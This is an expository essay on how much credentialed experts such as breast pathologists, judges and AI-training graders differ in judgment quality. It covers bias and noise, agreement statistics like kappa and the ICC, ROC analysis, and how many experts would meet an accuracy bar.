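# Variation in Judgment Quality Among Credentialed Experts

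## What counts as a reliable judgment, and who is being counted

Credentialed experts are people whose degree, licence or certification qualifies them to judge cases in a field, such as pathologists who read biopsies, judges who set sentences and engineers who review code. Researchers who give the same case to several experts often get different answers. When the correct answers later become known, some experts have been right far more often than others.

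In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, El Sheikh, Mansour and colleagues (2024) asked thirteen specialists in breast pathology from the United Kingdom and Ireland whether each of ten biopsies contained atypia, a cell abnormality that may precede cancer. On the fourth biopsy, seven said yes and six said no, so 42 of the 78 possible pairs of specialists disagreed. They still disagreed after two meetings to discuss the slides. Of the nine who voted again, three saw atypia and six did not. Under British screening guidelines, a woman without atypia returns to routine screening, while a woman with the flat form has a second procedure to remove tissue and, if it finds no cancer, a mammogram every year for five years.

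El Sheikh and colleagues chose these ten hard cases because local reviewers had already failed to agree on them, and even so all thirteen specialists gave the same answer on two. But everyone in the group was qualified, and a hospital that knew only their credentials could not have told them apart. Counting licences therefore cannot show how many credentialed people judge well enough for a given task. The headcount is the number of people who hold the credential, and the reliable pool is the number of them who meet a stated bar of accuracy on that task under the conditions in which they will work.

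The difference matters in practice to AI developers, who now buy expert judgment in bulk. Experts write answers for models to learn from, grade models' outputs and check the answer keys of benchmarks, the tests developers use to compare systems. Gold (2026), in *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, describes the work of Alice Chiao, a physician who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. Experts like her score a model's replies against a rubric they wrote after consulting others in their field, and training then pushes the model towards replies that score well. If the graders share a mistaken belief, training pushes the model towards that too. Mistakes in answer keys also spread to other benchmarks. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces errors in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in many subjects, into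 later benchmarks whose builders had assumed the old labels were correct.

Published figures on this workforce are mostly headcounts. Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI laboratories, hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. Gold wrote of "tens of thousands" of experts in February 2026. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article on what doctors and lawyers earn by training AI, cites Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, for a figure of over 100,000 doctors, lawyers, engineers and researchers. He also said the laboratories wanted three to four times what he could supply. Foody (2026) claimed more than five million experts in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, a November announcement of a funding round. These figures are unlikely to count the same thing,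 and none comes with a rate of correct judgments.

### Accuracy, agreement and the reference standard

Accuracy is how often a person's judgments match the truth. Because the truth is seldom known when the person judges, researchers compare the judgments with a reference standard, an answer they agree to treat as correct, such as a later outcome, a laboratory result or the consensus of a panel. Inter-rater reliability is how closely different people agree when they judge the same cases, and it can be measured without a reference standard.

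High reliability can go with poor accuracy, as four invented biopsies show.

| Biopsy | Truth | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | atypia | atypia | atypia | atypia |
| 2 | no atypia | atypia | atypia | no atypia |
| 3 | no atypia | atypia | atypia | no atypia |
| 4 | no atypia | no atypia | no atypia | no atypia |

A and B agree on all four biopsies and are wrong on two. C agrees with A on only two but makes no mistakes. A manager who saw their answers without the correct diagnoses would probably keep A and B and worry about C. Using the majority vote as the reference standard would make this mistake worse, because A and B would then score four out of four and C would score two. Among El Sheikh's thirteen specialists, one disagreed with most of the others. We cannot tell from the agreement figures whether that person was the weakest reader in the group or the best.

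If two doctors give two different diagnoses, at least one must be wrong, as the management scholar Olivier Sibony observes in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*. The same reasoning puts a minimum on the errors of the thirteen pathologists. They gave 130 answers before the meetings, and even if the majority was right about every slide, 33 answers, about a quarter of the total, were wrong. Agreement doesn't prove that the answers were right, since all thirteen could have been mistaken on the slide where they all saw atypia.

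That calculation assumes that each slide has one correct answer, which is hard to establish for atypia. The lesions these pathologists had to choose among all react alike to the usual laboratory stains, so the diagnosis depends on how the cells look. All ten women had benign tissue at the follow-up procedure and a normal first yearly mammogram, but those results leave open whether the cells on the original slide met the definition of atypia. Some of the specialists took a loss of the cells' normal orientation as a sign of atypia, while others took it as a sign that atypia was absent.

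In such fields the reference standard has to come from other experts. *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures* describes a typical procedure, in which three experienced pathologists read 240 slides separately and then agreed on a consensus diagnosis for each in meetings and webinars. This is sensible, and reading separately before discussion is a safeguard, but the result is still an opinion. Ten of the thirteen specialists first saw atypia in the seventh of El Sheikh's biopsies, but after the meetings six of the nine who voted did not. A reader who reported atypia would therefore have been marked correct by the first majority and wrong by the second.

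### Bias and noise

Bias is error in a consistent direction, and noise is unwanted variation between judgments that should be the same. *Noise* (2021), which Sibony wrote with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, popularised the distinction. In a summary of the book, Sibony and Sunstein compare two teams of shooters. One team's shots show bias because they cluster below and to the left of the bullseye. The other team's shots show noise because they scatter widely around the bullseye.

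For judgments that take the form of a number, Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, give the relation between the two:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias here is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors around that average. Suppose a tumour has a true volume of 30 millilitres and three oncologists estimate it at 24, 26 and 28. Their errors are −6, −4 and −2, so the bias is −4 and its square is 16. The errors differ from their average by 2, 0 and 2, so the squared noise is 8/3, or about 2.7. Squared bias and squared noise add up to about 18.7, which is also the average of the three squared errors. Most of the error in this example is bias. Averaging the three estimates would cancel the noise but give 26, which is still 4 millilitres too low.

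Kahneman told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that an organisation can measure noise among its experts without knowing the correct answer. It gives the same realistic case to people who do interchangeable work and compares how much their judgments differ. Kahneman and his co-authors call this a noise audit. Executives at one insurance company expected underwriters to differ by about 10 percent, but the actual difference was closer to 55 percent. A noise audit would find nothing wrong with experts A and B, though, because they make the same mistakes.

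### Which differences selection can remove

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide noise by its source. Their example is a pair of judges in one courthouse who each sentence the same ten offenders. If Judge A's sentences are longer on average than Judge B's, the difference is level noise, which is variation in general severity. If both judges then rank the offenders by the punishment they deserve, their rankings will also differ, because A may be tough in general but mild about certain offences, while B may be lenient except when the victim was vulnerable. This is pattern noise, which is variation in how each judge reacts to particular cases. Judge A will also sentence somewhat differently when she is tired and hurried than on a good day, which is occasion noise.

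The book files occasion noise under pattern noise, as the part that does not last. If the name pattern noise goes only to the part that does last, and the parts vary independently, the equation reads:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise² + occasion noise²

System noise is the square root of the sum of its squared components, so the largest component counts the most. For example, with invented figures of 2 years of prison for level noise, 3 for pattern noise and 1 for occasion noise, system noise is √14, or about 3.7 years. Eliminating occasion noise would reduce it only to 3.6 years, while eliminating pattern noise would reduce it to 2.2. Sibony and Sunstein think pattern noise is the largest of the three in many settings.

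This division matters for selection, because choosing better people improves judgments only if the differences between them last. A pathologist who calls atypia too readily this month will probably do so next month, and a test can identify her. A grader who errs mainly on children's cases is harder to identify, since the test must include enough of those cases, but the weakness is stable and sending those cases to someone else may be enough to fix it. An entrance test can't screen out bad afternoons, and a test taken in a single sitting may favor whoever happened to have a good one.

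Occasion noise is not always small. According to figures cited in *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, pathologists who reread the same biopsy material after six months agreed with their own earlier report 92 percent of the time for invasive cancer but only 53 percent for benign tissue with atypia. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey that put the same 19 surgical cases to surgeons at different times. On 12 of the cases, at least a fifth of the answers reversed. Some of those surgeons may have changed their minds for good reasons, so the reversals set only an upper limit on occasion noise, though that limit is high.

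Sibony qualifies this in the McKinsey interview, saying that better diagnosticians are both less biased and less noisy. If he is right, consistency is a lasting trait, and anyone choosing experts can favour the consistent ones by testing them more than once. But selection cannot make a person's remaining lapses predictable, and it cannot remove a bias that the whole profession shares, because no candidate is free of it.

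Some evidence from AI evaluation suggests that simply removing outlying experts does little to reduce disagreement. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 yes-or-no grades that 186 physicians gave to AI answers on health questions. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4 percent of the variation in grades, a share the paper equates with level noise. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by 0.06 of a percentage point. The paper attributes the unexplained 81.8 percent to pattern and occasion noise together. This most likely overstates both, because the model has no term for the individual case, so the unexplained share also includes real differences between good and bad answers. With a median of two graders per case, the data could hardly separate pattern noise from occasion noise.

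The 2.4 percent measures leniency, so it does not prove that the physicians were equally good. Two physicians who pass the same share of answers can pass different answers, and one of them may be right much more often. HealthBench has no independent truth to check their judgments against.

### Task, bar and working conditions

Counting the reliable experts in a field requires three choices. One is the task, which must be defined more narrowly than "reading breast biopsies." *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens* (Elmore, Longton and Carney, 2015) tested pathologists on biopsies whose diagnoses experts had already established. Agreement was 96 percent for invasive cancer and 48 percent for atypia, according to the pathologist Andrew Beck in *Progress in Medicine* (2015). The specimens were harder than everyday ones, so both figures may be low for ordinary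 practice. Even so, the same group of licensed pathologists could include many who reliably diagnose invasive cancer and few who reliably diagnose atypia.

The accuracy that counts as good enough should depend on the consequences of a mistake and on how the judgment will be used. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* notes that pairs of nearly equivalent answers may serve as training data, where noise averages out over many examples, but make poor benchmark items, because each label is then treated as the truth. A laboratory could therefore reasonably accept a noisier grader for training data than for a benchmark, but it would have to guard against bias in both.

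Working conditions are the easiest of the three to forget. El Sheikh's specialists agreed 64.1 percent of the time when each read alone and 77.2 percent after their two meetings, so a figure for one arrangement can't be applied to the other. Remote work for AI companies adds another complication. Mint reports that Mercor uses an AI system to interview applicants by video, and that it has caught some of its contractors using AI to critique the AI. An expert's accuracy in an interview is weak evidence of the quality of work she later submits if a chatbot did it.

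Once those choices are made, the first step is to choose a measure of judgment quality, because percent correct and agreement with colleagues can rank people differently. The next is to find how much experts in the field usually vary, which indicates how much there is to gain by choosing among them. Credentials, exam scores and experience can then serve as a quick first screen before a test on cases with trusted answers. The test scores need to be adjusted for fatigue, workload and other differences between the test and the job. The last step is to calculate how many people from the original headcount remain.

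## Choosing a measure of judgment quality

The choice of measure depends first on whether the correct answers are known. If a hospital has follow-up results for its biopsies, it can score each pathologist against them. Otherwise, it can only compare the pathologists' reports with one another.

### Percent agreement and kappa

Percent agreement is the share of cases on which two raters gave the same answer. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures for language data, recommends it as a baseline but warns that it overstates reliability when one answer is much more common than the others. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, used a list of 72 codes for labelling teachers' messages, and a typical message received about two. Two coders who each choose two codes, with none in common, still agree on 68 of the 72 yes-or-no decisions,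 or 94 percent.

Kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters read 100 cases and agree on 90. Chance agreement here means the rate at which they would agree if each kept the same overall share of yes answers but gave them at random.

| | Each flags 50 cases | Each flags 10 cases |
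|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 45 | 5 |
| Only the first flags | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second flags | 5 | 5 |
| Neither flags | 45 | 85 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

In the right-hand column, chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.82, so kappa is 0.08 divided by 0.18. Kappa can fall much further. In *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) give an example in which two raters agree on 90 of 100 cases but never on the rarer answer, and kappa is −0.05. In real data from *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters agreed 97 percent of the time on one item, but Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, was 0.027.

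The low value is informative, even though statisticians call this result a paradox. When one rater in the right-hand column flags a case, the other flags it only half the time. If the flagged cases are suspected cancers, that disagreement matters, and 0.44 indicates it better than 90 percent does.

The main problem with kappa is that it changes with the mix of cases even when the raters stay the same. Suppose two raters each correctly classify 95 percent of positive cases and 95 percent of negative ones, and make their errors independently. They agree on 90.5 percent of cases whatever the mix, but their kappa is 0.81 if half the cases are positive, 0.61 if one in ten is, and 0.14 if one in a hundred is. A kappa from a specialist clinic, where disease is common, is therefore a poor guide to the same doctors' agreement in a screening programme, and comparing kappas from the two settings is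 a typical misuse.

Several alternatives are more stable. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends AC1, and Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer the B-statistic. Both equal 0.88 for the right-hand column above, but such a high figure also hides the poor agreement on flagged cases. Reporting agreement on each answer separately, as Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed, is more informative. Positive agreement is twice the number of cases both raters flagged, divided by the total number of flags they gave, or 10/20 (50 percent) here. Negative agreement is 170/180 (94 percent).

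Researchers often translate kappa into words, but the words depend on the scale. A kappa of 0.70 is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale and "moderate" on McHugh's, and *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System* includes both scales. *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment* reports that Landis and Koch themselves described their cut-offs as arbitrary. Neither label would be an adequate threshold for a reliable pool.

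Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses on an ordered scale, such as mild, moderate and severe. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, can be used when answers are missing, such as when each expert has graded only part of the material.

### The intraclass correlation

For scores on a numerical scale, researchers usually report the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between cases:

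ICC = variance between cases / (variance between cases + error variance)

Error variance can include all three parts of system noise. The judges in the previous section had 2 years of level noise, 3 of pattern noise and 1 of occasion noise. If the offenders' deserved sentences have a standard deviation of 4 years, the ICC is 16/(16 + 4 + 9 + 1), or 0.53.

That version measures absolute agreement. The consistency version leaves level noise out of the denominator and gives 16/26, or 0.62. It suits tasks where only the ranking of cases matters, such as choosing the ten best grant applications when every reviewer reads them all. Sentencing is not such a task, because an offender serves the number of years the judge names. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, advise computing both, since a consistency figure well above the agreement figure shows that some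 raters are systematically harsher than others.

Like kappa, the ICC depends on the cases as well as the raters. With an error variance of 4, it is 0.75 for a set of cases whose true values have a variance of 12, but 0.50 for a more uniform set with a variance of 4, even though the raters are equally precise in both. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, therefore suggest at least 30 varied cases and three raters. They call values below 0.5 poor and values above 0.9 excellent, and they apply those labels to the whole confidence interval, the range of plausible values around the estimate. A test designer could still inflate the ICC by adding very good and very bad cases that are easy to tell apart.

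Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark note in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* that a single dataset's interrater reliability can range from poor to almost perfect depending on the coefficient, so a researcher could also search for the coefficient that gives the most favorable result.

### Averaging several experts

If several experts rate each case and their errors are independent, averaging cancels part of the error. With k raters, the error variance falls to 1/k of its former size while the differences between cases remain. This gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

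ICC of the average = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

where the ICC on the right is that of a single rater. With an ICC of 0.25 and nine raters, the average has an ICC of 2.25/3, or 0.75. In *Development of a Performance Monitoring Instrument for Rating Explosives Search Dog Performance*, the ICC for ratings of how well handlers could control their dogs was 0.168 for one rater and 0.752 for the average, which is what the formula predicts for fifteen raters.

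People misuse the formula's result when they quote the reliability of an average as if it were the reliability of each rater. *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment* reports an ICC of 0.31 for one rater's judgments of accuracy and 0.99 for the average of 265 raters, both from the same ratings. A company that will have one expert grade each answer needs the single-rater figure.

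A reliable average can also be wrong, because the ICC counts any difference between cases that the raters agree on as real. Suppose graders of AI answers all give higher marks to longer answers, whether or not the length helps. Those extra marks add to the differences between cases in the ICC's numerator, so the shared mistake raises the ICC, and averaging more graders raises it further. With enough graders, the average becomes a very precise measure of quality and length combined.

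### What agreement implies about accuracy

Under strict assumptions, agreement does reveal accuracy. Suppose two experts answer yes-or-no questions, the first is right with probability p1 and the second with probability p2, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is:

a = p1 × p2 + (1 − p1) × (1 − p2)

Now let m = 2p − 1 for each expert, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. Replacing each p with (1 + m)/2 and simplifying gives:

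2a − 1 = m1 × m2

If two equally accurate experts agree 75 percent of the time, m² is 0.5, m is about 0.71, and each is right about 85 percent of the time. Agreement is lower than accuracy here because an error by either expert is enough to produce a disagreement.

The result assumes that each question has one correct answer, that both experts do better than guessing, and that they are equally good. Two people who are each right 15 percent of the time would also agree 75 percent of the time. So would an infallible expert and a colleague who is right 75 percent of the time, and their agreement rate does not show which of them is better. With three or more experts, the agreement rates of the different pairs provide enough equations to estimate each expert's accuracy, and latent-class models build on this.

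Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, if only because some cases are harder than others. Both experts are more likely to err on the hard cases, which raises their agreement and makes the formula overestimate their accuracy. El Sheikh's pathologists agreed 64.1 percent of the time when reading alone, which implies under the formula that each was right about 77 percent of the time. But at least a quarter of their answers were wrong, as the previous section showed, so their true average accuracy was at most 75 percent. After their meetings, they agreed 77.2 percent of the time, which would raise the formula's estimate to 87 percent. Some of that gain may be real, but colleagues who have just persuaded each other no longer err independently.

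A shared misconception causes a larger error. Suppose that one case in five has a feature that misleads both experts, and that on the rest each is right 90 percent of the time, independently. Each expert is right on 72 percent of all cases, but they agree on 86 percent, so the formula gives an accuracy of 92 percent. *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions* (2024) describes the extreme, in which the raters' correct decisions are almost perfectly correlated and their answers match on nearly every case. Their agreement is then no evidence of how often they are right.

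Gold items, which are test cases with trusted answers, can be used to look for shared errors. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) does this for people and image-recognition networks by comparing how often two observers are both right or both wrong with the rate expected from their accuracies. If two observers are each right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, they should both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of cases. The actual figure could be anywhere from 80 to 100 percent, and a figure near 100 would mean that consulting the second observer adds almost nothing.

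### A blind test of agreement as a measure of quality

Liu and colleagues tested directly whether agreement tracks quality. Three trained people and five language models labelled 2,560 messages from a platform that schoolteachers use for AI help with their work. They used 72 codes, which describe things like grading or lesson planning. The researchers measured agreement by Jaccard similarity, the number of codes that both raters assigned to a message divided by the number that at least one of them assigned, so codes that neither rater used did not count as agreement. Pairs of people averaged 0.52 and pairs of a person and a model averaged 0.30, so the models did worse by the usual standard of agreement with people.

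An education researcher who had taken no part in the coding then compared 855 pairs of code sets without knowing who or what had produced them. In 555 of the pairs, one set came from a person and the other from a model. The researcher had a preference in 515 of these, choosing the person's set 265 times and the model's 250 times, a difference well within chance. Results varied widely among models, though. Claude Opus 4.8 won 59 percent of its comparisons with people and Claude Haiku 4.5 won 37 percent, so a different selection of models could have shifted the total toward either people or models.

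The results for individual codes are more relevant to shared error. The human coders agreed fairly well on when a message concerned skills in English language arts, with a similarity of 0.48. Where they and the models differed on that code, the verifier endorsed 61 percent of the models' uses of it and only 30 percent of the human coders'. The pattern was reversed for support tailored to pupils at different levels, where the verifier endorsed 86 percent of the human coders' uses and 27 percent of the models'. Liu and colleagues think that the human coders shared too narrow a reading of some codes. That seems plausible, since the three coders had completed three rounds of calibration and written a joint protocol before they started, and calibration can spread a narrow reading as easily as a good one.

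But there was only one verifier, and another expert might have sided with the human coders. The percentages for individual codes are also based on a median of 18 disputed pairs, so some of the gaps are probably due to chance. The study is good evidence that agreement can fail to predict an independent expert's preference, but much weaker evidence that the human coders were wrong about any given code.

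### Sensitivity and specificity

When trusted answers exist, yes-or-no judgments call for two numbers:

sensitivity = positive cases flagged / all positive cases

specificity = negative cases cleared / all negative cases

Suppose a pathologist reads 1,000 biopsies, of which 100 contain atypia. She correctly flags 80 of those 100 and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900. Her sensitivity is 80 percent and her specificity is 90 percent. She is right on 890 biopsies, or 89 percent. A colleague who never reports atypia is right on 900, so he would rank above her by percent correct even though his sensitivity is zero.

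Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that an expert flags. It is often mistaken for the chance that a flagged case is positive. The pathologist flagged 170 biopsies and 80 of them contained atypia, so that chance is 47 percent, and it would be lower if atypia were rarer. Sensitivity and specificity do not change just because positive cases become rarer, so they generalize from one workplace to another better than kappa does. They do change if the cases become harder, so a test full of textbook examples will overstate both.

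Both numbers also depend on the reference standard. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) compares two classifiers, one that matches human raters and one that is right on 96 percent of positive items but only 80 percent of negative ones. The first scores higher against the truth, but the second scores slightly higher against a panel of three raters.

### Separating skill from threshold with an ROC curve

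Two experts can be equally good at telling cases apart and still give different answers, because one requires more evidence before saying yes. Suppose two pathologists examine the same 100 biopsies, half of them with atypia, and their private suspicion scores, from 1 to 4, match on every biopsy.

| Suspicion score | Biopsies with atypia | Biopsies without atypia |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 1 |
| 3 | 17 | 7 |
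| 2 | 7 | 17 |
| 1 | 1 | 25 |

The strict pathologist reports atypia only at a score of 4, which gives a sensitivity of 50 percent and a specificity of 98 percent. The lenient one reports it at 2 or above, which gives a sensitivity of 98 percent and a specificity of 50 percent. Their reports differ on 48 of the 100 biopsies and their kappa is 0.22, even though they see the same thing in every slide.

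A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate, which is 1 minus specificity, at every possible threshold. Both pathologists lie on the same curve, which passes through a sensitivity of 50 percent at a false-positive rate of 2 percent, 84 percent at 16 percent, and 98 percent at 50 percent. Greater skill bends the curve closer to the top left corner, where an expert would catch every positive case and raise no false alarms. An expert's position on the curve depends on the threshold they use.

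The area under the curve summarises skill in one number, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect sorting gives 1, and these two pathologists both have 0.90.

The distinction matters for selection. Each pathologist is right on 74 biopsies, so a bar of 80 percent correct would exclude both. If their employer told them to report atypia at 3 or above, each would be right on 84 and they would agree on every slide. That instruction would cost much less than recruiting new pathologists. But the best threshold is not necessarily the one that gives the most correct answers, since missing a cancer may do far more harm than ordering an unnecessary procedure.

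Employers misuse the area under the curve when they treat it as a measure of decision quality. An expert with an excellent curve and a badly chosen threshold will still make poor decisions. The area also doesn't measure whether stated probabilities match how often events happen. A forecaster who gives 90 percent to every event that happens and 80 percent to every event that doesn't would earn a perfect 1. The Brier score would reveal the problem because it penalises the distance between a stated probability and the outcome.

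Drawing a curve also requires graded answers. An expert who says only yes or no gives a single point, and many curves pass through one point. The simplest remedy is to ask for a suspicion score with each answer. Where that is impossible, researchers have to add assumptions, as they have done to estimate radiologists' skill and thresholds.

### Matching the measure to the task

Accuracy measures should come first wherever trusted answers exist, even if only for a small sample of cases, because only they can reveal an error that all the experts share.

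| Correct answers known? | Kind of judgment | Suitable measure | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes or no | Sensitivity and specificity, reported together | Test cases must be as hard as those in the job |
| Yes | Graded suspicion or confidence | ROC curve and the area under it | Check the threshold separately |
| Yes | Stated probability | Brier score | Needs many resolved cases |
| Yes | Number | Mean squared error, split into bias and noise | A few huge errors can dominate |
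| No | Yes or no, two raters | Kappa, with positive and negative agreement | Changes with the mix of cases |
| No | Ordered categories, two raters | Weighted kappa | Depends on the credit given for near misses |
| No | Categories, with many raters or missing answers | Krippendorff's alpha | High values can reflect shared errors |
| No | Several labels per case | Jaccard similarity | Low values need not mean poor work |
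| No | Number, one expert per case | Single-rater ICC for absolute agreement | Rises when the cases vary more |
| No | Number, average of several experts | Average-rater ICC, from the Spearman-Brown formula | Does not describe any one expert |
| No | Yes or no, accuracy wanted | 2a − 1 = m1 × m2 | Shared errors make experts look too accurate |

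## How widely radiologists and pathologists differ on the same cases

Researchers can show the same slide or X-ray to many doctors, so radiology and pathology provide some of the best evidence on how much credentialed experts differ. The breast biopsy study by Elmore and colleagues is useful because it tested ordinary practitioners rather than specialists.

### Breast biopsies

Elmore and colleagues recruited pathologists in eight US states who read breast biopsies as part of their normal work. Of the 115 who finished, only six had fellowship training in breast pathology. Each read 60 biopsies, with one slide per biopsy and no time limit, for a total of 6,900 diagnoses. The slides came from a pool of 240, and a panel of three internationally known breast pathologists had agreed on a reference diagnosis for each. The participants' diagnoses matched the panel's 75.3 percent of the time.

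Their agreement varied greatly by diagnosis. Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells fill the milk ducts but have not spread beyond them, falls between atypia and invasive cancer.

| Panel's diagnosis | Slides | Participants who agreed | Gave a more serious diagnosis | Gave a less serious diagnosis | Panel members' own first readings that agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 72 | 87% | 13% | n/a | 91% |
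| Atypia | 72 | 48% | 17% | 35% | 80% |
| DCIS | 73 | 84% | 3% | 13% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 23 | 96% | n/a | 4% | 97% |

Errors in either direction can harm patients. A pathologist who reports atypia as DCIS may send a woman for surgery, radiation or hormone treatment she doesn't need, while one who reports it as benign may leave her without extra monitoring.

The three panel members also disagreed with one another. When they first read the slides alone, they all gave the same diagnosis on 180 of the 240. Their individual readings matched the eventual consensus 90.3 percent of the time, but that figure is inflated because each member had a say in the consensus. Elmore and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predict patients' outcomes better than the participants' do. As a check, they used the participants' most common answer as the reference standard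 for 17 slides where it differed from the consensus and the panel had initially split. The results changed very little.

Some of the disagreement is probably occasion noise. According to *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, pathologists rereading DCIS cases agreed with their own earlier reports 84 percent of the time. Like the rates for invasive cancer and atypia in the first section, that is close to the rate at which Elmore's participants agreed with the panel. The comparison is loose because the figures come from different slides and different people. But if a pathologist often changes her mind about atypia, we shouldn't treat every disagreement with the panel as evidence of a lasting weakness.

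Pathologists who read more breast biopsies matched the panel somewhat more often. The rate was 72 percent for those who read fewer than five a week and 80 percent for those who read 20 or more, although only nine people were in the second group. Pathologists with a primary academic appointment scored 81 percent, against 74 percent for those with no academic affiliation, a difference of about four slides in a set of 60. That difference would be a weak basis for choosing one person over another. The later section on screening covers what experience and exams can predict.

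The participants had some idea of when they might be wrong. They wanted a second opinion on 36 percent of their readings, and matched the panel on 63 percent of those and 82 percent of the rest. But nearly half of their disagreements with the panel were on readings for which they had not wanted a second opinion. A hospital that relied on its pathologists to refer their own doubtful slides would miss those disagreements.

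### How many of the 115 would meet a bar

Elmore and colleagues found that disagreement was spread widely across pathologists rather than concentrated in a few. The size of that spread can be estimated from the confidence interval around the average, which runs from 73.4 to 77.0 percent. The interval implies a standard error of about 0.92 percentage points. Multiplying by the square root of 115 gives 9.8 points, which combines, under the paper's formula, the spread of the pathologists' scores with an allowance for luck on a test of 60 slides. That allowance is about 5.6 points, so:

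spread of scores² = 9.8² − 5.6² ≈ 8.0²

The scores themselves also contain luck, since equally good pathologists would not all get the same result on 60 slides. Subtracting it leaves the real differences:

real spread² = 8.0² − 5.6² ≈ 5.7²

If the pathologists' underlying rates of agreement follow a bell curve with an average of 75.3 percent and a standard deviation of about 6 points, about 80 percent of pathologists would reach 70 percent agreement on these slides. About 20 percent would reach 80 percent agreement, and at most 1 percent would reach 90. Ninety percent is a very demanding standard, since the panel members themselves averaged only 90.3.

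The same calculation for atypia alone gives a real spread of between 10 and 18 points. The range is wide because each pathologist saw only 18 such slides and the paper rounds the interval to whole numbers. About 1 to 11 percent of the pathologists would then score at least 70 percent on atypia. These estimates are rough, but they show that when the task is hard, there can be far fewer reliable pathologists than pathologists overall.

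### Do hard cases explain the disagreement?

Many pathologists objected to how people understood the study. CLP's *A highly criticized JAMA study raises public anxiety and professional frustration* describes their concern that it seemed to show nearly a quarter of breast biopsy readings are wrong. They had good grounds, since atypia made up 30 percent of the test slides but only 4 to 10 percent of biopsies in practice. Pathologists at work can also examine several slides per patient, order special stains and consult a colleague, none of which the study allowed. However, about three quarters of the participants who answered a question about the test cases said they always or often saw similar cases.

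Elmore, Nelson and colleagues then estimated how often pathologists would disagree with the reference diagnosis on an ordinary mix of cases, in *Variability in Pathologists’ Interpretations of Individual Breast Biopsy Slides* (2016). They combined the test results with data on how common each diagnosis is among women aged 50 to 59. According to The ASCO Post, a pathologist reading a single slide would disagree about 8 percent of the time, roughly a third of the rate in the test sets. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites a similar rate from a hospital quality check of real diagnoses, in which pathologists reread 4,950 biopsies before surgery and disagreed with the original report on 403, or about 8 percent.

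The critics were right about the headline figure, but a diagnosis of atypia is less trustworthy in the ordinary mix of biopsies than in the test sets. The panel confirmed 74 percent of the participants' atypia diagnoses in the test sets. Medical Xpress' *Pathologists often disagree on breast biopsy results when diagnosing DCIS* (2016) reports that the panel would downgrade half of such diagnoses to benign in the ordinary mix. Benign biopsies are so much more common than atypia that even a small share of them, mistaken for atypia, equals the number of real cases.

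An average over ordinary cases can also hide poor judgment on the hard ones. If atypia makes up 5 percent of biopsies, a pathologist who gets every case of it wrong loses only 5 percentage points of accuracy. A test set full of difficult slides overstates how often pathologists err at work, but it is a more efficient way to identify who can handle the slides where expertise matters most.

In *Roche Digital Pathology Dx whole slide imaging system*, Wharton, Ranger-Moore and colleagues (2025) tested pathologists on a much broader range of work. Sixteen board-certified pathologists at four sites each reread about 500 archived cases from many organs, once with a microscope and once on a screen. Other pathologists compared the results with the original reports and counted a major disagreement whenever the difference would significantly affect the patient's care. The rate of major disagreement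 was 7.39 percent with the microscope and 8.00 percent on the screen. Most of the sixteen had rates of about 5 to 10 percent, so most would meet a standard of no major disagreement in 90 percent of cases, but only a minority could meet a standard of 95 percent.

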